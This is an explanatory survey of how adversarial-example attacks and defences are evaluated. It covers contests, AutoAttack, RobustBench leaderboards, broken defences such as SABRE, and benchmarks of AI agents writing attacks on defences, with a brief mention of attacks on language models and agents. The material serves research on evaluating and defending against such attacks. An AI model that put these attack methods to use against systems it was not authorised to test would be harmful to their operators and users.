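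Even with deep search, an attacker could do better by building on earlier attacks. The ninth-round adversary, which built on the previous eight, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training it took 26% as much computing as training the final KataGo, including KataGo's original training. Other attackers can also reuse published work, so a defence can be less safe than the computing needed to attack it from scratch suggests.

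Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that a Go program might become fully robust if it could train on enough different attacks. If they are right, defenders mainly lack attacks to train on, and a new attack helps them most when it differs from those they already have.

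## Fixed attack suites, leaderboards and automated attackers

Before 2017, a defence usually faced a new attack only if some researcher chose to test the two together, so its score depended heavily on who had tested it. Public contests and leaderboards tested every entry against the same opponents. They also turned the arms-race standard into rankings, and what counted as a good attack depended on each ranking's scoring rules.

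### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, organised a contest for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain that when a new attack beats a defence, it is hard to tell whether the attack is strong or the researcher built the defence badly. A new defence may also hold up only because nobody has tried the right attack on it. So the organisers brought in independent teams, hoping that competitors trying to win would test each other's work harder than designers test their own.

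Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret photographs. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The ℓ∞ budget was 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels, chosen at random for each batch of 100 photographs. Attackers could not see or query the defences.

An untargeted attack *a* received the score

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,N} \sum_{d \in D} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\, d(a(x_k)) \ne y_k \,\big],$$

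where D is the set of defences, N is the number of pictures, and the bracket equals 1 when defence *d* gives the altered picture a wrong label and 0 otherwise. A defence's score was the share of altered pictures it labelled correctly, averaged over all attacks. After the contest, the organisers also worked out each entry's result against its single most difficult opponent.

| Entry | Average score | Against its worst opponent |
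|---|---|---|
| Defence, 1st place (TSAIL) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Defence, 24th place (Rafael Moraes) | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Untargeted attack, 1st place (TSAIL) | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Untargeted attack, 2nd place (Sangxia) | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Untargeted attack, fast gradient sign baseline | 34.6% | 1.7% |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its defence was the denoiser that Uesato and colleagues later reduced to 0% accuracy.

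Ranking attacks by their total number of successes favours those that work against many defences. The published totals imply that 105 defences counted towards the attack scores, so completely defeating any one of them added just under one percentage point. An attack scored as much for beating the weakest defence as for being the only one to beat the strongest. Sangxia's attack had a success rate of at least 34% against every defence in the contest, but finished half a point behind TSAIL's. It arguably had the better claim to first place by the arms-race standard.

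Averaging the scores protected the defences in the same way. About 145 attacks counted towards the defence scores, so the attack that reduced TSAIL's accuracy to 11.8% lowered the team's score by only 0.6 points. Even the worst-opponent figures slightly overstate the defences' robustness, because they are calculated as if the attacker used the same attack on every picture.

TSAIL's untargeted attack suited these rules well. It added momentum to an iterative gradient attack:

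$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}\big(x^t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g^{t+1})\big).$$

The running total *g* includes earlier gradients, and μ sets how fast they fade. Accumulating gradients this way keeps the search from overfitting to one network. TSAIL also attacked a weighted average of the logits of eight networks at once, since a picture that fools all eight has a better chance of fooling a ninth. Both ideas improve transfer to unseen networks, the only thing the contest measured.

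Kurakin and colleagues described a competition as an "intermediate form of evaluation", more demanding than a designer's own tests and less conclusive than a proof. A 2018 successor, the *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, came closer to a real arms race because attackers could query individual models and adapt to them, while defenders improved their models in response.

### One network and many attackers

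Mądry's group did the opposite and let anyone attack a single defended network. For *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using PGD examples. They published its design, its training code and a digital fingerprint of its weights, but kept the weights themselves secret. The fingerprint let people check later that nobody had swapped the network. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test digits, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3, and the leaderboard ranked attacks by how far they lowered the network's accuracy.

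The best black-box entry reduced accuracy to 92.76%. The group released the weights in October 2017 and soon after opened a white-box leaderboard, which ran until May 2022.

| White-box attack on the digit network | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
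| Adaptive version of the same attack | early 2019 | 88.06% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Restarting ordinary PGD 50 times lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, more than all the new methods of the next four years combined. From early 2019 to August 2021, the record improved by 0.06 points, or six of 10,000 digit images. The ranking favours attacks that work especially well against one strong defence, and there was soon little room left for improvement.

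A companion contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), used a network that classified colour images and let attackers change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Twenty steps of PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 47.04% in December 2017, and by August 2018 the best entry had reduced it to 44.71%.

### AutoAttack

These contests tested attacks well, but someone with a new defence still had to choose and set up the attacks to run against it. PGD alone needs a step size, a number of steps and a loss function. A designer who chooses badly, or who stops adjusting once the defence looks good, gets a score that overstates the defence's robustness.

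Croce and Hein took those choices away from the designer in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Their *AutoAttack* combines four attacks into an attack suite, a fixed set run together as a standard test.

**APGD with the cross-entropy loss** is a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves their size when the loss stops rising fast enough. It uses the ordinary training loss and takes 100 steps.

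**APGD with the difference of logits ratio** runs the same search on another loss. The ordinary loss can lose its gradient when a network's logits are very large, which is how defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) gives the basic form of the replacement as

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

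where the *z* are logits and π₁ and π₃ are the labels with the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 still gives −0.5, so a defence gains nothing by inflating them. AutoAttack uses a targeted version and aims at nine wrong labels in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

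**FAB** searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging change within the budget. FAB also tries nine target labels.

**Square Attack** changes randomly placed squares in the picture, keeps the changes that help fool the network, and stops after 5,000 queries. Because it uses no gradients, it can expose a network that seems robust only because its gradients are hidden.

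Each of the four attacks runs only on the pictures where all earlier attacks failed. The final accuracy is therefore a worst case for each picture, which counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein fixed AutoAttack's settings, such as the 100 steps and the 5,000 queries, for everybody, so a designer who hopes a defence will survive can no longer adjust them.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from papers at recent leading conferences. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than 10 points. The suite needed about as much computing as the original evaluations had used on average, so most of the research teams could have found the lower figures without much more computing.

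### RobustBench and its rules

AutoAttack made it practical to rank defences continuously. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard whose maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves. Its best-known table covers CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels.

The leaderboard admits only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same answer each time they see a picture, and run no optimisation loop before answering. These rules exclude the main designs behind the shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients that attackers had to work around in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs usually make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works on all of them. They concede that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them if somebody finds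 a reliable test.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of networks that meet RobustBench's rules, so the leaderboard has two accuracy columns, one for AutoAttack and one for the lowest known accuracy. If an outside researcher designs an attack for a particular network and gets a lower accuracy, the leaderboard ranks the network by that figure, because it is a tighter upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy. RobustBench does not require such attacks because they take a long time and "cannot be standardized by definition".

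The leaderboard also flags scores that look unreliable. On a k-Winners-Take-All network, for instance, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is one of the 2018 warning signs of gradient masking. The full AutoAttack suite reduced the network's accuracy to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues measured the 0.16% accuracy on a different network with the same kind of defence.

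### How older defences have held up

The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's challenge has faced public attack for about nine years. Its accuracy under attack was 47.04% in December 2017, 44.71% in August 2018 and 44.04% in RobustBench's April 2026 standings. It has fallen by only three points since the challenge opened to white-box attacks.

Four later defences in the same table, from 2019 and 2020, have accuracies under attack of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, compared with 0.0% for an undefended network. All four label unaltered pictures more accurately than Mądry's network does, and two appeared at major conferences.

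Nobody has proved that 44.04% is close to the true figure. But this network has been scrutinised far more than most of its rivals and its figure has fallen very little, which is about the best evidence that attacks alone can provide. However, so many researchers have tested new attacks on this network and one other popular one that Croce and colleagues suspect some attacks of overfitting to them. An attack that lowers the figure for either network by another tenth of a point may be no better than earlier attacks when used on other networks.

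### Did progress level off?

In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argued that the best defences had stopped improving. He showed a plot of the best CIFAR-10 accuracy over time. In 2020 the trend had made him fairly optimistic, because extending it would have put the record at around 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, he said, "we plateaued." The count of over 9,000 papers in ten years comes from the same talk, but Carlini's own summary there was "very limited progress", which is slightly milder than the "nowhere" that Casper passed on.

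The table below uses the RobustBench standings to check this. It lists each network that held the record when it appeared, going by its conference or preprint date. All the figures come from today's attacks, so weak early evaluations do not inflate the older networks' scores.

| Published | Main idea | Best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | Training on PGD examples (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.04% |
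| ICML 2019 | Pre-training | 54.92% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Pushing adversarial training to its limits | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Better data augmentation | 66.56% |
| ICML 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 70.69% |
| BMVC 2023 | Improved network design, 50 million synthetic pictures | 71.07% |
| ICML 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 73.71% |

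The record rose by about 22 points in the two and a half years to October 2020, and by about 8 points in the nearly four years after that. Carlini plotted accuracy *p* on a logit scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which keeps a projected trend from passing 100%. If the pace up to October 2020 had continued on that scale, the record would have reached about 88% by mid-2024, close to his estimate.

The record barely moved in 2021 and 2022, so "plateaued" describes those years well, but it is too strong for the whole period. Progress slowed to roughly a quarter of its earlier pace, then picked up a little in 2023. The later gains are also less encouraging, because they came largely from adding huge numbers of synthetic pictures to much the same training method. Even the leading model, which labels 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, fails on another 20% when an attacker can change each colour value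 by 8 levels.

No entry in the April 2026 standings dates from later than 2024. Progress may have plateaued again, or fewer people may be submitting networks, since by February 2026 the RobustBench code had not changed for about eleven months. On ImageNet, with half the perturbation budget, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 62.12% for the top model, MeanSparse Swin-L.

### Defences that suit the test

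AutoAttack is static and known in advance, so designers can run it on every idea and submit only the one with the highest score. Some of the submitted networks will score well because AutoAttack works badly on them.

The standings contain three examples in which designers took an existing robust network and added a component to it.

| Added component | AutoAttack, original network | AutoAttack, with component | Best known, with component |
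|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the BMVC 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on the March 2021 network | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component raised the network's AutoAttack score, but a better-chosen attack then brought the score below that of the original network. For MeanSparse, the attackers used the differentiable stand-in from 2018. For the neural ODE block, they made adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the modified one. If RobustBench used AutoAttack alone, it would rank a MeanSparse network first.

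The original networks have not all faced equally determined attackers, so these comparisons somewhat favour them. But outside evaluations have barely lowered the figures for the ordinary adversarially trained networks in the table. Sixteen entries have a best known figure below their AutoAttack figure. For twelve of them the difference is under 0.4 points, and eleven of those differences come from running one additional general-purpose attack. The other four, which lost between 2 and 11 points, are the three in the table above and k-Winners-Take-All. The warning flag marked the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All networks but neither of the MeanSparse ones.

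This suggests that AutoAttack is accurate on familiar designs but less dependable on new ones, where researchers most want an answer. Most of the entries have no outside evaluation, so there may be more cases like these.

A fixed suite is useful because it sets a common minimum for evaluation. Before 2020, a paper could report a defence as strong when four standard attacks, with no tuning, would have broken it completely. Designers can now check for this before submitting, and reviewers can check too. RobustBench treats the suite and adaptive attacks as complementary, and the figures support this. AutoAttack rules out the weakest claims with little effort, so people who design adaptive attacks have fewer defences to examine. The risk is that readers mistake this minimum for a full evaluation.

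### Automated attackers

Adaptive attacks are scarce partly because researchers get little credit for them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) observes that the field doesn't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Published attack papers tend to identify a new kind of failure and break eight, ten or thirteen defences at once. This leaves many defences that no outsider has examined. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents could attack defences instead.

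The researchers started with 612,495 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course that rewrites published defences as short, clean exercises.

*AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and the agent has to return altered images. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The first version appeared in March 2025, and the July 2025 version added newer results.

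| Agent | Exercise defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Testing only on the exercises' tidy code would have missed most of this difference.

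The researchers split the task into four steps to see where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the 51 research defences. It got 31 of them running in a usable form. It failed at this first step on the other 20, often because it could not untangle the code that prepares each picture. It obtained gradients for 22 defences, a one-step attack worked on 13, and a multi-step attack worked on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version.

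Those are software engineering failures, which show little about whether an agent can design an attack. In the later steps, when a defence had obfuscated gradients that misdirected the multi-step attack, the agent never found the right fix. Finding that fix is the part of an adaptive attack that takes the most judgement. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, but giving the agent the relevant paper did not help it much.

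Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. In March 2026, the newest model on the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, was still Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best published figures are therefore well over a year old, and current agents may do much better.

The 2025 results are already hard to reconcile with the claim of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An agent that reads a defence's code, writes an attack for it, checks the result and revises the attack is carrying out an adaptive attack, and a combination of agents succeeded on more than a third of real defences. The narrower claim that no fixed procedure will beat every defence still holds. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents can also invent general methods for attacking language models.

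The cost of AI agents may matter as much as their skill at attacking. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees, while human experts can need days. A leaderboard could afford to have agents attack every new entry, perhaps including the designs that RobustBench now excludes.

Surviving such an agent would still be only weak evidence that a defence is sound. If all 51 research defences were breakable, the best combination of agents had a 37% chance of breaking a typical one. Its failure to break a defence would then multiply the odds that the defence is sound by only 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.6.

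## When defeating a defence shows little progress

A successful attack can also be weak evidence of progress. Some attacks reduce a well-known defence's accuracy to 0% without showing that the defence is weaker than its designers said or that the attack is better than older ones.

### Attacks outside the threat model

In 2017, Mądry's group invited attacks on a handwritten-digit network. Under the best attack on the leaderboard, the network still labelled 88.00% of digits correctly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cut that to 0% with a very simple attack, after dropping the rule that no pixel may change by more than 0.3 and requiring only that a person could still read the digit. The attack left alone every pixel within two steps of a bright one and changed the rest of the background without limit. A second attack, which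 used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit at a random angle. For half the digits, it found an error within six tries.

Let 𝒮 be the set of changes that a defence's designers claim it resists, and 𝒯 a larger set that includes all of 𝒮, such as every change that leaves the digit readable. The worst change in 𝒯 is at least as bad as the worst change in 𝒮, so true robust accuracy under the two sets satisfies

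$$R_{\mathcal{T}}(f) \;\le\; R_{\mathcal{S}}(f).$$

The background attack shows that the left side is 0%, but the right side could still be anywhere from 0% to 88%, and Mądry's group had made a claim only about the right side. Even a certificate would have stayed valid, because it covers only changes in 𝒮.

The 0% does count against a hope that many people had for this research. According to Gilmer and colleagues, whose team included Goodfellow, the 2014 paper with the panda treated distance limits as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems. The best defences turned out to train directly on the distance used for scoring, and their protection does not seem to carry over.

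In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each of the nine ICLR defences within the limits its designers had set, so the rows of their table use different perturbation budgets. A large fall in accuracy therefore usually contradicted something the designers had published.

Readers can easily miss a mismatch in budgets. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested PubDef, a defence built to resist adversarial examples made on other networks. One attack succeeded 99.3% of the time, but it could change each colour value by up to 16 levels, whereas PubDef's own paper had used a limit of 4. They warn in a footnote that the two sets of numbers are not comparable. A reader who saw only the 99.3% would probably conclude that PubDef had failed.

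### SABRE and the minus sign

An attack can also obey every limit and still show little progress if the defence never worked. The one-line correction that cut SABRE's robust accuracy to 0% was the first of four breaks, and Carlini made the last by changing a single character.

SABRE filters a picture and then passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at 8 levels, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper for 2024. Some of the paper's results could not have come from a working evaluation. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% with no attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. The paper also reported accuracy of about 93% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any picture solid grey. When Carlini gave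 GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and told it which passage or figure to look at, it spotted both problems.

After each break, SABRE's designers released a changed version of the code.

| Version | Why the supplied attack failed | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A crude stand-in replaced a gradient that was already usable | Remove the stand-in | 0% |
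| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient pointing the wrong way | Add a stand-in for the rounding | 0% |
| Third | Another rounding step had a gradient of zero | Skip the rounding during the search | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy | Put a minus sign before the step size | 4% |

The second result is for a network that Carlini had to train himself from the published code. He broke the third version on the day its designers finished releasing it.

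He demonstrated the fourth break in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, without naming the defence. The network labelled 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, and the designers' own attack raised this to 100% on the sample he used. He reasoned that stepping in the opposite direction should lower accuracy. When he changed the sign of the step, accuracy fell to 5%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

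Responding to an early draft of the criticism, SABRE's designers wrote that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best existing attack for each input, and had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work. Carlini replied that their paper never stated this definition, and that if resisting a fixed list of attacks were enough, hundreds of papers had already managed it. The designers thought accuracy rose under attack because the filter also removed noise present in ordinary inputs. They accepted that the first break worked, but did not check the adversarial examples Carlini offered them from the fourth break.

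As with the attack on k-Winners-Take-All, the size of the drop overstates the advance. The minus sign lowered SABRE's score by far more than all attacks since 2017 combined have lowered that of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, but it introduced no new technique. Anyone who noticed the impossible numbers already had good reason, before running any attack, to expect that the defence could be broken.

Correcting SABRE's score was still worth doing, and it also exposed a weakness in peer review. Carlini asks what hope there is for evaluating the defences of complex real products if reviewers can't tell a defence with 90% robust accuracy from one with 0%.

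Some people object that anyone can pick out a bad paper, and that critics should judge a field by its best work. Carlini addressed this objection in the same talk by turning to the plot of the best CIFAR-10 scores. The objection also applies to judging attacks. Lowering a network's accuracy under attack by half a point, when dozens of teams have already attacked it, may well be harder and more informative than lowering SABRE's to zero.

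### White-box attacks on equal terms

A new attack has to beat older attacks as well as defences, and researchers have often compared attacks unfairly, even if by accident. They test on different networks, use faulty implementations of rival attacks, or let the new attack run for longer. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to compare gradient attacks fairly. They tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks.

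Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per picture, counting both forward passes (to get an answer) and backward passes (to get a gradient). Counting steps would have been less fair, because some attacks use several passes per step. Software wrapped around each network counted the passes, stopped the attack at the limit and kept the best adversarial example it had found. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget, the software searched for the smallest budget at which they succeeded.

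The score covers all budgets at once. Let ρₐ(ε) be the network's accuracy after attack *a* with budget ε. A stronger attack pushes this curve down sooner, so the area under it is smaller:

$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon .$$

Let A* be the same area when every picture gets the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found, and let ε₀ be the budget at which this combined attack fools the network on everything. The attack's *optimality* is then

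$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*},$$

where ρ(0) is accuracy without an attack. For example, if ρ(0) is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 levels, the whole box has an area of 9. If the combined attack leaves an area of 3 and attack *a* leaves 4, its optimality is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or about 83%. Cinà and colleagues averaged this over the networks.

The results supported few claims of superiority. The clearest winner was σ-zero, an attack that changes as few values as possible. It scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.3% for the runner-up. (AttackBench and σ-zero share a lead author, but favouritism is unlikely to explain a 13-point margin.) Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the top five attacks all scored between 90.8% and 92.9%. Under ℓ∞, the targeted form of APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, came first with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. BIM, a simple attack from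 2016 that iterates the fast gradient sign method, scored 94.6% and 98%.

Differences between implementations of the same attack were much larger. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, one library's version of APGD scored 97% and the inventors' code scored 39.1%, apparently because the two used different loss functions by default. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the inventors' code scored 90.9% and another library's version about 26%. That library restarted the attack five times and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. So a researcher who compares a new attack with a weak implementation of a leading method can report a 50-point gain without having improved on the method.

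However, equal budgets favour some attacks over others. Many implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack take 10,000 steps for each value of the constant *c* that they try, but Cinà and colleagues limited the whole search to 2,000 passes. A real attacker with a copy of the network has no reason to stop at 2,000. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps is not meaningful. AttackBench is therefore a better guide to which attack to run first than to how robust a network is. No single attack reached 100%, so anyone measuring robustness will still find smaller changes by running several attacks than by running only the best one.

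### Transfer attacks on equal terms

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) criticised unfair comparisons of transfer attacks, which reuse adversarial examples made on another network. In a later, larger test, Zhao and colleagues ran 23 attacks against 11 defences. They sorted the attacks into five families and gave all the attacks in a family the same settings, with enough steps for each to converge.

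One family of attacks alters the picture at random before computing each gradient, so that the result depends less on the details of one network. The earliest, DI, resizes and pads the picture. Later papers reported that their own methods, such as VT, which adds random noise, beat DI. But those methods averaged the gradient over several altered copies at each step, while the papers ran DI with only one. The success rates below are for pictures made on one network, Inception-v3, and tested on another, ResNet-50.

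| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

VT beat DI by three points in the unfair comparison but lost by eight when both attacks used the same number of copies. With equal numbers of copies, DI beat all four of its successors. Admix, one of the two newest, did worst in several of the tests.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and tested them on eight networks and five defences. Admix did have a higher average success rate than DI, 56.6% against 49.6%, but DEM, which is close to DI with several copies per step, averaged 68.1%. This fits the explanation that the copies made the difference, although DEM also varies the resizing more. In the same tests, two attacks that adjust their step sizes as they go,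 AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, well below the 52.7% of an older method that they should have improved on.

Some later attacks do look much better. OPS, the newest in DI's family, averaged 91.2%, more than 40 points ahead of DI. Extra copies might explain part of that lead, but they gave DI only 11 points in the 2023 test. A fair comparison can still show progress, and it helps distinguish OPS from AI-FGTM, since each came with a paper reporting that it beat its predecessors.

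Even a fair comparison of attacks doesn't always produce a winner, because the ranking can depend on the defence. Zhao and colleagues tested two defences, NRP and DiffPure, that clean up an image before it is classified.

| Attack | Success against NRP | Success against DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| CDA | 3.9% | 62.0% |

PGD's changes look like fine grain, while CDA uses a trained image generator to make smoother changes that look more like parts of a picture. NRP was trained on smooth changes. DiffPure adds fine random noise and then removes it, so it copes best with grain. Someone who tested against only one of these defences could conclude that either attack was stronger, depending on which defence they chose, and could cite the defeat of a published defence as evidence.

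Attacks held to the same ℓ∞ limit may not be equally hard to see. All 23 attacks obeyed the same limit, but on five measures of visual similarity, nearly all of them altered pictures more noticeably than plain PGD did. Ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of pictures and judged those from generators like CDA's to be the worst. The networks labelled almost every CDA picture "harp", which would soon reveal the attack. By these measures, the transfer attacks owed some of their success to more visible changes.

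### Rules without a real attacker

If the limit doesn't track what people can see, its purpose is unclear. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that somebody would need undetectable changes to attack, and could not find a convincing one. The attackers they found had far more freedom. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop it or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Spammers make their images from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

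Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only by a small distance. These distances also poorly reflect how different two pictures look to a person. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most pictures it is a large change under any of the usual distance measures.

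"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposed a simple check called the *test set attack*, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the network gets the picture wrong. Adversarial training raised the error rate of Mądry's larger CIFAR-10 network on unaltered pictures from 4.8% to 12.7%, so this attack would succeed more than twice as often afterwards.

Goodfellow, though a co-author, dissented from part of this argument in a separate passage of the same paper. The number of mistakes matters less in security, he argued, than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other networks. Designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack by asking how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a share *q* of all inputs come from attackers, every mistake costs the same, and a network has accuracy *A* on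 ordinary inputs and *R* on attacked ones. A defended network (*d*) then makes fewer mistakes than an undefended one (*u*) when

$$q \;>\; \frac{A_u - A_d}{(A_u - A_d) + (R_d - R_u)} .$$

Mądry's network has an accuracy of 95.2% on ordinary inputs without the defence and 87.3% with it. Under attack, the undefended network gets about 0% and the defended one at most 44.04%, so *q* has to exceed 7.9/(7.9 + 44.04), or about 15%. If better attacks lower the 44.04%, the threshold rises. Few image classifiers are likely to get one input in seven from attackers, but a mistake that an attacker has chosen may do much more harm than an ordinary one, which would lower the threshold.

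### The system around the model

Another complaint is that researchers attack a model in isolation from the system around it. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, point out that all 31 defences against adversarial examples in IBM's open-source toolbox change the model itself. The usual tests leave out passwords, logs and people who notice odd behaviour.

Their main example is a 2023 paper about hospital records. An employee looks up a patient without permission, then makes other requests to hide this from a model meant to detect unusual access. The attack assumes that the employee, a nurse or doctor, has full knowledge of the model. When the employee also knew every request in the log, 77% of the forbidden requests and 100% of the covering requests went undetected. With only part of the log, the figures fell to 70% and 25%. Eykholt and colleagues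 estimate that even this partial knowledge amounts to 30% of a typical week's log, or nearly 25,000 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Only IT staff are likely to have such access, and they could bypass the model altogether.

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that reviewers are too lenient with attacks and too strict with defences, which have to be nearly perfect. SABRE's acceptance suggests that reviewers are not always so strict with defences. Eykholt and colleagues also argue that every attacker first has to study the target, usually by sending it many strange inputs, and that a defender could notice this and step in early. Researchers who test a model in isolation don't account for this possibility.

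Transfer attacks are a difficult case for this argument because the attacker can do all the preparation on another network. Zhao and colleagues tried theirs on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose design and training data they did not know. Out of 100 pictures per attack, plain PGD changed the service's top label for 55 and the best generator for 94. Watching for suspicious queries would not have helped much. However, these pictures used a large budget of 16 levels, and changing the top label is far from causing harm.

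### Why small changes still matter

The usual reply to the realism critique, given in the 2019 guide, is that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Resisting small changes is then necessary but not sufficient. In the earlier inequality, if 𝒮 contains the small changes and 𝒯 contains everything a realistic attacker might do to a picture, an attack that succeeds within 𝒮 also succeeds within 𝒯, but a defence that withstands everything in 𝒮 may still fail against something else in 𝒯.

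The reply has a gap, because the inequality concerns only what an attacker may change. A white-box attacker who makes tiny changes has less freedom than the spammer but far more knowledge of the defence. A defence that fails against an attacker with full access to its gradients may therefore still stop a spammer.

In his talk, Carlini made a network classify a cat as guacamole and immediately added that this "is not a real threat." He has given three reasons to study the problem anyway, and they don't all involve realistic attackers. The first is that production systems now depend on the robustness of the models inside them, as he wrote in the SABRE paper. The second is that an attacker gives a good estimate of the worst case. If somebody who is trying to make a model fail cannot do it, the model is unlikely to fail by chance. The third is that any five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole,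 so a network that can't is missing something that people have, whether or not anyone exploits the gap.

Gilmer's criticism applies mainly to the practical reason. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that researchers could present work on small changes as machine learning research instead of security research, which is roughly what the other two reasons do. The worst-case argument still needs care, because it covers only the changes the attacker was free to try. For example, a network could resist every change of up to 8 levels and still fail to recognise a stop sign that the wind has blown over.

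## The same standard applied to language models

Researchers who attack language models have less trouble naming a realistic attacker than those who attack image models. People try to get chatbots to help with crimes, and companies now give models access to email, files and payments, which thieves would like to control. But the artificial rules of the image research made results measurable, and nobody has found good replacements for them.

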